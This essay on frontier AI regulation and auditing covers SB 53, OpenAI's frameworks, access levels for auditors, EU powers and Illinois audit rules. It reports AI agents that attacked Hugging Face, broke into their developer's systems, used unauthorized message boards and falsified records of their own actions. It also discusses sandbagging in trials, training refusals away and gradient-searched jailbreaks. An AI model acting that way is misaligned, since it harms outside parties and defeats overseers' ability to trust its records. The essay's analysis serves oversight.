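A different problem with OpenAI's own reading is that it depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no robust test for. It used substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. The other evidence in the system card was mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI took to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks.

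OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence that the model had it. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy as well, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. SB 53 has no procedure for settling what an unclear framework means before a release, so a lawsuit would have to settle it. The statute allows a defense of reasonable, good-faith mistake against a charge of making a false statement, but not against a charge of failing to comply with the framework.

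In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it, in place of the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as its own policy. After the attack on Hugging Face that July, Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability. The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework defines its top cyber tier in almost the same words, but its description of the tier doesn't include an instruction to halt.

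California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Its caption cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. A company can therefore be sued over its safety statements even when they go beyond its SB 53 framework, although no court has yet ruled on these claims.

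### What disclosure can achieve by itself

The Midas Project could make its accusation within days because OpenAI had published both its framework and its system card, so anyone could compare them. Disclosure lets rivals, journalists and employees do some of a regulator's work at very little cost to the state.

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will disclose information even without a law. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that buyers can treat a seller's silence as bad news. Sellers with anything better than the worst news then have a reason to disclose it.

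Suppose five developers sell similar models and each has run the same safety test. Their scores are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and each knows only its own. Customers will pay $1 million for each point of safety they expect. If nobody publishes a score, customers expect the average, 50, and pay every developer $50 million.

The developers with 90 and 70 would earn more by publishing, so they do. Customers now know that the silent developers have 50, 30 and 10, an average of 30. The developer with 50 therefore gains $20 million by publishing too. That leaves 30 and 10, with an average of 20, so the developer with 30 also publishes. Only the developer with 10 is left, and customers can work out its score without a report.

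This works only if a developer can stay silent but can't lie. If customers can't check scores, the developer with a score of 10 can announce 90, and so can everyone else. Customers then learn nothing from the announcements and pay all five developers $50 million each. The safest developer gets $40 million less than it would if it could prove its score.

Developers also have less reason to improve their models when customers can't check scores. Suppose the developer with a score of 50 could raise it to 90 for $20 million. If customers can check scores, they will pay $40 million more for the model, and the developer gains $20 million. If they can't, then even if they knew that the average of the five scores had risen from 50 to 58, they would pay only $8 million more, and the developer would lose $12 million by making its model safer.

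The argument also assumes that customers know every developer has run the test. If some may not have, a developer with a terrible result can keep quiet, and customers can't distinguish it from one that never ran the test. And it assumes that customers will pay for safety. A hospital cares whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that gives less help to a terrorist on another continent. Catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who never bought the product, so the market alone will probably reward developers for disclosing those risks much less than the example suggests.

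SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to say something about their assessments and exposing them to penalties if they lie. But a penalty deters lying only if someone can discover the lie. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a released model, but they can't repeat an unpublished trial with novices or see how employees use an unreleased model.

The reports are also hard to compare. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that system cards vary widely in detail and can create a false impression that one developer's models are safer than another's. The California Legislature called for "standardized" reporting in the opening findings of SB 53, but it left the format and the tests to each developer. If one developer reports results from a quiz and another reports results from a trial with novices, neither customers nor lawmakers can rank them.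 This makes it harder for lawmakers to use the reports to decide which rules to write next.

### The reward for vague promises

The main objection to SB 53's design is that it punishes companies for making precise promises. In August 2025, before the law took effect, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI released a coding model a week later that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. Anyone could see the problem because xAI had named a test and a number. If it had promised "appropriate honesty testing", nobody could have shown that it broke its promise, and it would have faced much less legal risk under SB 53.

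Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher reports that the compliance framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She was writing for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, but OpenAI's documents show the same pattern. Its Preparedness Framework lists specific safeguards for each threshold, while the document it now uses to comply with SB 53 commits it to "appropriate safety mitigations" that bring risks down to "acceptable levels".

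Even the more detailed document left OpenAI a lot of discretion. Months before the dispute, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had published *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

The binding document commits the company to less than the voluntary one, but there are respectable reasons for keeping both. OpenAI says it wants its own policy to evolve with the science and to go beyond the law in places. If the law required a company to put everything in one binding document, the company might well delete the ambitious parts. The ban on false statements also covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so it can't safely claim to follow a voluntary policy that it ignores.

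Precise thresholds can also distort testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a very costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. A legal penalty would add to this pressure. OpenAI's reliance on the absence of long-range autonomy shows how much can depend on one such judgment.

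One response is for the law to specify more of what a framework must contain. California's list of ten topics is a start, since a developer can't leave out a subject because it is awkward. But a company can address a topic without committing to anything. For instance, OpenAI's new framework covers harmful manipulation, which the European Code of Practice includes among its main risks. But the framework describes the company's approach as "exploratory" and sets no tiers for this risk. A stronger rule would make the developer name the test it uses, the result that would cross the threshold, and what it would do next. The developer could still choose a weak test, but everyone would know which test it had chosen. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make as it implements the law.

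Minimum standards go further by taking some of the choice away. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where an expert private board writes the rules that companies follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar body for AI could set a minimum test for whether a model helps with biological weapons. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, counters that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. This is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute, where it could take years to remove, but a much weaker one against a standards board that can revise its rules every few months. Such a board would need independent experts, though, and the companies employ many of the people who know the subject best.

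A less burdensome response is to review changes before they take effect. California could require a developer to publish a weakened commitment, say, 30 days before relying on it, but let it strengthen its safeguards immediately. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its wording before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to do so or to follow the stricter reading in the meantime. With some planning, OpenAI could still have weakened its commitment, but critics and officials could have responded while they could still affect the release.

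### The European route

The EU's AI Act requires providers covered by its rules on systemic risk to evaluate their models, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Companies can't rewrite these duties. Because the duties are broad, the European Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains in much more detail how to fulfill them. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a company writes a framework and then prepares a report on each covered model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

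Signing the Code is optional, but the Act's duties apply either way. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show the AI Office that it complies by other adequate means. The main benefit of signing is therefore a clearer and more predictable way to satisfy the regulator.

If a developer drops the trial with novices from its framework, California's SB 53 stops holding it to that promise once it has properly changed the document. In the EU, the developer must still evaluate the model by methods that reflect the state of the art, so the AI Office can ask what replaced the trial and whether the replacement is good enough. The same difference applies to OpenAI's new framework, which also serves as the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations, and under SB 53 it largely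 decides what is appropriate, while under the AI Act the regulator can disagree.

The European approach therefore handles vague promises better, provided that the AI Office has enough staff and is willing to challenge companies' judgments. But it gives outsiders less information, because the full framework and model reports go to the regulator and the public may see only summaries. A watchdog group could find it harder to raise a challenge in Europe like the Midas Project's in California, which could start from a table the company itself had published.

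## What external auditors need to see

The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card, but it had no way to check whether the system card was accurate. To check that, an outsider needs access to information the company doesn't publish, and how much access they need depends on the question they are trying to answer.

### Three jobs called auditing

A compliance auditor works mostly from records and might never use the system being audited. To check that the developer of the biology chatbot ran its promised trial with novices, the auditor needs the framework as it stood on the release date, the trial's plan and raw results, the record of who approved the release, and a chance to talk to those people.

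A model evaluator needs the version of the model that the company will release, ideally a second version without its safeguards, and enough time and computing power to test both.

Incident investigators arrive after something has gone wrong, so to find out what happened and why, they depend on what the company has kept: logs of what the model did, the instructions it received, and the model itself, so that they can rerun the situation with one thing changed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR wants companies to log their models' misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, including how training and deployment led to them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

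The White House accord asks for an "external auditor or evaluator", so a company could apparently hire someone to evaluate its models or someone to audit its practices, without doing both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors do both. An evaluator who looks only at the model may approve it even if anyone in the company's building can copy the weights. Few people are good at both jobs, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to bring in specialists.

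### Degrees of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave the first full account of how an auditor's access limits what an audit can find. With black-box access, the auditor writes prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer), and can fine-tune it, which means training it further. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" for access to everything around the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

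When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, companies that volunteered for outside audits were, as far as the public knew, giving auditors little more than black-box access. That access is still useful, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit because the auditor can see how the system behaves, whatever its internal workings. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act. It argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

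Auditors who rely on querying a chatbot can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets past the chatbot's safeguards. An auditor who tries 10,000 prompts at random has about a 10% chance of finding one that works, and would need to try about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Skilled testers do much better than random, but they still can't show that no such prompt exists.

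White-box access makes the search much more efficient. The auditor can compute gradients to find which small changes to the input would push the model toward a forbidden answer, and then make those changes. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would almost never think of them. The method is harder to apply to text than to images because words can't change by tiny amounts. Still, Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks on open ones.

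An auditor who fine-tunes a model can learn what someone who stole its weights could get out of it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model may still have the knowledge needed to answer them. Researchers have shown that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo the refusals almost entirely.

Activations can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the model didn't do this. If the auditor trains a simple classifier on the activations and it can't tell whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence, since the model can hardly tailor its answers to something it doesn't represent. However, a classifier can also fail because it is a poor one, and Casper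 and colleagues acknowledged that these methods were far from reliable in 2024.

An auditor can use the company's documents and logs to decide where to look. If the company's own tests covered viruses thoroughly and toxins barely at all, the auditor can concentrate on toxins. Brundage and colleagues add interviews with staff, which can reveal how the company makes decisions when its practice differs from its written policy.

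### Checking a claim about biological weapons

Suppose the chatbot's developer sets its threshold at 10 percentage points. The chatbot crosses it if novices who use the chatbot succeed at harmless stand-in tasks at a rate more than 10 points higher than novices with only a search engine. The developer runs the trial, reports a difference of 4 points, and releases the chatbot as below the threshold. The table lists seven ways this result could mislead, with a rough judgment of whether each kind of access, used alone, would expose the problem.

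| What might be wrong | Queries | Internal values and fine-tuning | Documents and logs | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives dangerous help if a user rephrases the question | Likely | Likely | Possibly | Possibly |
| It refuses, but a thief could train the refusals away | Rarely | Likely | Possibly | Possibly |
| The model did worse in the trial than it was able to | Rarely | Possibly | Possibly | Rarely |
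| The developer ran several trials and reported the best | Only by repeating the trial | Only by repeating the trial | Likely | Likely |
| The trial used an earlier version of the model | Only by repeating the trial | Possibly, with both versions | Likely | Likely |
| Staff are using a more capable, unreleased model | No | No | Possibly | Likely |
| The developer forged its records | No | No | Rarely | Possibly |

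Testing the model isn't enough to detect selective reporting. Suppose the chatbot's true advantage is 12 points, above the threshold of 10, and luck in the choice of participants gives each trial a standard error of 5 points. A single trial would still come out below 10 about 34% of the time. If the developer runs three trials and publishes only the lowest result, the chance that the published figure is below 10 rises to about 72%. An auditor with access only to the chatbot could repeat the trial at considerable expense, but might also get a low result by chance. The company's records would show that it ran three trials and reported one.

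Refusals can make the result misleading even if the records are honest. If the chatbot declined every question in the trial, the novices who used it would have done little better than the others, and the 4 points would measure the safeguards more than the model. Whether this matters depends on what the framework's threshold refers to. If the company promised that the model itself lacks the ability, the auditor has to test a version without safeguards.

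An auditor could not determine whether 10 points is the right threshold, even with full access, because that is a judgment about how much risk other people should bear. A compliance auditor would normally take the company's threshold as given.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which combine access, time and independence into a single grade.

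| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; undisclosed training runs |
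| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, any process or employee, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word, so in the example this audit would probably catch the rephrased question and little else. An AAL-2 auditor would reproduce a sample of the company's tests and check that the model under test was the one on sale, which should expose the selective reporting and the outdated version. Finding a secret, more capable model generally requires AAL-3, where the auditor can account for how the company uses its computing power. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for cases where the auditor must assume the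 company is cheating, and they compare it to verifying an arms control treaty.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon, but described both dates as uncertain. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate models, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits. Even so, they say frankly that AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits, which companies could use now, can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are much less likely to catch fraud.

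Brundage and colleagues repeatedly warn of what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. The main chatbot may be well controlled while employees use an internal version with broader permissions. The company may relax a filter the week after the auditor leaves. It may protect its public service very well but store its model weights carelessly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when they change. Illinois's yearly audits suit things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, but they fit this approach poorly because a finding about a particular model could be out of date within weeks.

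### METR's six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to the most detailed public example of an outside investigation at a frontier developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of that investigation. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its analysis.

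OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they collaborated, whether they concealed their actions, and whether the test had encouraged the behavior. (An agent here is a running copy of a model that uses software tools to carry out a task.) The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's investigation and plans for repair. METR thinks an incident investigation should also establish how training produced the behavior and whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, but the agreement excluded both questions.

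METR's investigation covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records it saw dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but METR did not investigate either.

Within those limits, METR had deep access. It received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with the models' unedited written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. It also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. But it couldn't query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't rerun the events with different instructions to test what had caused the agents' actions. It also had no direct access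 to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data.

The additional visits greatly improved METR's results. METR began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. During the second visit, it took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It found the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the attack, which suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI checked this on a larger sample, put its own estimate at roughly 30%, and then supplied a much fuller set. METR repeated the exercise with 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely agent or script. It learned only from the fuller set that some agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, its report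 would have missed this.

METR still had very little time for so much material, so it relied heavily on AI to read it. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and was also the model behind about 5% of the agents. METR found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing, and couldn't rule out that it had been deceptive. Giving investigators more transcripts won't solve this problem if they can use only the company's own models to examine the company's models.

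OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. METR had the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations of the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. As a safeguard, METR could state at the top of the report whether readers were missing anything important. METR wrote there that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

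METR acknowledges that its wish for companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected its judgment calls during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. One commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted to the discussion site LessWrong argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. The commenter called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes and decides for itself what to ask and what to publish.

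The criticism of the terms seems right, but the findings still have value. OpenAI allowed METR to publish much that was embarrassing, and collected more data when METR showed that the first sets were incomplete. The main weakness is that OpenAI could have refused to cooperate at any stage. METR also did not see OpenAI's own technical report before publication and had no mandate to verify it, so the existence of METR's report is no reason to be more confident in OpenAI's account of its safeguards.

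### What the EU can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to use two powers over providers of general-purpose models without the provider's invitation. Article 91 of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. According to the official summary, the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

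The Commission normally requests documents before it evaluates a model. As Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, it can move on to an evaluation if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if its scientific panel issues an alert about a systemic risk. A provider that refuses can face a fine. In the biological weapons example, the AI Office could use Article 91 to request the records of every trial, then use Article 92 to have its own experts test the chatbot.

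A separate regulation, in force since August 10, covers the technical means of access, the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would have let the Commission demand model weights and access to the computers that host the model, which is close to the white-box access that Casper and colleagues wanted.

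The AI Office began using its power to request documents almost at once. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

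In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into outside organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

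By early December 2026 the AI Office had apparently not used its power to demand access to a model. Legal uncertainty may be one reason. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and OpenAI describes the main model in the Hugging Face attack as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. A shortage of staff may be another reason. The unit that would evaluate models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By comparison, METR needed three people, six days and a very large amount of computing to answer seven narrow questions about one incident.

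### Weights, secrets and dangerous knowledge

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access to their models. Model weights are very valuable to a competitor or a hostile government, and each new person with access increases the risk of a leak or theft. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", which lets an auditor work with a model's internals without holding a copy. The auditor sends an analysis to the company's servers, which run it on the real model and return only the results. Certain combinations of results would let a clever auditor reconstruct the weights, so the company needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone else has to decide whether the objection is fair.

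Alternatively, the auditor can examine the model in a secure room on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors routinely visit nuclear facilities. METR's visits to OpenAI followed roughly this pattern. Engineers are also developing secure hardware that would hide the model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. Hiding the tests matters because a company that sees them can train its model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues report trials of such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The trials used only small models that were not in commercial use.

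The usual way to protect trade secrets is a contract with penalties for disclosure, as in financial auditing. Companies considering a merger also use "clean teams", people who may read a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would give their own side an advantage. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may be less of a threat than a company's own researchers, whom competitors are always trying to hire. That is a fair point about any single auditor, but there are few qualified firms, and one that works for several developers at once could unintentionally carry ideas between them.

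Dangerous knowledge is harder to deal with. An evaluator who receives the chatbot without its safeguards has access to the information they are meant to withhold, and a full account of how the evaluator got a usable plan out of it would help the next person to try. Some redaction is therefore clearly justified on public safety grounds. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the board, and in some cases a regulator, receive the complete report while the public gets a summary. Preferably, the company would not decide alone what to remove, since it could also use redaction to hide embarrassing findings.

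Audits also take up staff time that the company would rather spend on other work. OpenAI's researchers answered METR's questions and assembled data during their own investigation, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct exactly when each agent acted with the time and computing power available. Better logs would have saved both sides work, and a company that expects an audit can design them in advance.

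If a company still refuses to share information, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should assume that the information is unfavorable, unless the company has an adequate justification. Similarly, financial auditors qualify their opinion or decline to give one when a client withholds records. Drawing this inference gives the company a reason to cooperate without giving the auditor a right to see everything, but only if someone reads the auditor's opinion and cares about it.

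### Researchers without an invitation

Anyone with an account can test a released model, and many academics and hobbyists do. Unlike METR in its work at OpenAI, they choose their own questions and need nobody's approval to publish. But a researcher who tries to get weapons advice from a chatbot usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company may close the account, and in the United States the researcher may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

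A safe harbor would protect researchers who follow stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Protecting accounts is important because losing one can end a research project before any legal action begins.

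Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That helps someone who finds a way to steal other users' data from a chatbot. It may not help someone who shows that the chatbot explains how to culture a pathogen, because that is a safety failure but perhaps not a security flaw in the ordinary sense. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing the researcher or closing their account. California's SB 53 has no safe harbor for outside testers.

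A broad safe harbor is risky because a researcher and a would-be terrorist may type the same words. If a company promised never to suspend anyone who claimed to be doing research, it would lose one of its own safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend protection that depends on following established good practice and doesn't leave a "liability gap", in which someone harmed by a careless tester can't sue anybody. In practice, researchers might have to register before testing, report dangerous findings privately first, and leave the working details out of what they publish. A university or an independent body could run the registration so that the company doesn't choose its own critics.

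Even with full protection, uninvited researchers would have only black-box access to released products. In the biological weapons example, they could find the rephrased question that gets past the safeguards, probably faster than a small audit team because there are many more of them. But they would have no way to learn that the developer had run the trial three times.

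## Who may audit, who pays and who checks the auditor

An auditor with excellent access can still write a misleading report if an honest one would lose it a client. The reliability of an audit therefore depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work. Illinois is the only American state that has included rules on these matters in a binding audit duty for frontier developers. The duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California's legislature removed an audit duty from SB 53 before passing it, and New York's dropped one that had been in an earlier version of the RAISE Act.

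### The Illinois audit, step by step

Suppose the developer of the biology chatbot earns enough to count as a large frontier developer. From January 1, 2028, an act of the Illinois General Assembly requires it to "annually retain" a third party to audit its compliance. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public might not see the results of one that starts in 2028 until well into 2029.

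The developer chooses the auditor and doesn't need the state's approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI has nothing comparable yet, so the first few auditors will largely decide what a proper audit is.

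Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, such as shares, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the results, for example by offering a bonus for a clean report. These rules don't clearly forbid the auditor from selling the developer other services, which was a well-known problem in accounting. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. The developer also seems free to replace an auditor who wrote a harsh report.

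The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The word "materials" clearly covers the plans and results of the trial with novices, but it may not cover the chatbot itself or interviews with staff, which an auditor may need in order to check that the records are accurate.

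The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks, and false statements. The duty to report serious incidents is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported them all. Levi and colleagues and the law firm Cooley both describe the audit as covering the whole act, which is broader than what the text says. The act would let developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law's audits included incident reporting, even though the act's own audit does not.

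The auditor must then say whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the act doesn't define. Imagine that the chatbot's framework promises a trial with 200 novices before every release. The developer releases five models in a year and runs the full trial for four, but tests the fifth on only 90 people to meet a launch date. If about half of the participants succeed, the smaller trial raises the standard error of the comparison from about 7 percentage points to about 10.5, which is more than the 10-point difference set as the danger threshold. One auditor might call four full trials out of five substantial compliance, while another might not, particularly if the fifth model was the most capable.

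The developer's duty to comply with its framework isn't qualified by the word "substantially", so an auditor could report substantial compliance by a developer that had broken the law. If the auditor considers the small trial a material deviation, the report must describe it, explain the reasons for it and recommend improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. It must list the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

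Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a short summary on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer writes the summary itself and chooses the redactions, on much the same grounds as in California. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act entitles them only to a version "with redactions". Lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some complete reports anyway, since another clause exempts any they hold from public records requests. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards.

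Skipping the audit carries a civil penalty, but the act creates no routine check on whether the auditor did the work well.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat once had a similar arrangement for factories. Plants with a high potential for pollution had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to test an alternative, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

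Their experiment covered 473 plants. In the control group, 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. They sent other engineers to repeat some of the auditors' readings soon afterwards, without telling the auditors in advance which ones. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

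Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked in both groups and were more honest under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from having better auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

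A simple calculation shows why the changes could have such a large effect. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from a client it expects to keep for five more years. If a critical report would lose the client, writing one costs the firm $5 million. A false clean report would cost it $20 million of other business if exposed, so lying is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 25%. If a regulator assigns the auditor and fixes the fee, a critical report costs the firm nothing, and even a small chance of exposure makes honesty more profitable.

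Illinois has banned the crudest incentive, payment for a good result, but has left the $5 million in place, and the developer still decides who gets next year's contract. AI auditors may resist this pressure better than the Gujarat auditors did. Their names will be on public reports about some of the most closely watched companies in the world, and several of the existing organizations are nonprofits whose staff joined because they worry about AI. Still, an honest auditor can lose work to a more accommodating one, and over time that affects which auditors developers deal with.

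The rechecks are harder to copy in AI audits. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney a few weeks later and expect roughly the same reading. A second trial with novices would be expensive, and its result could by chance differ from the first by several points. But a second auditor could cheaply reread a sample of the records and check whether the first auditor noticed, for example, that the developer ran three trials and reported only one. In the United States, a public board created after the Enron scandal already does something similar in accounting by inspecting the firms that audit listed companies.

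A more important difference is that Gujarat's regulator set the pollution limits, so a plant whose auditor started telling the truth had to clean up or risk a penalty. In Illinois, the auditor checks the developer against a framework the developer wrote, so a developer facing an honest auditor could either run the trial it promised or promise less next time. Better auditors would make the reports more accurate but might not make the models safer.

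The experiment also can't show which change mattered most, since the plants got nearly all of them together. A state that copied only the random assignment might get much less benefit.

### Registered, hired and embedded auditors

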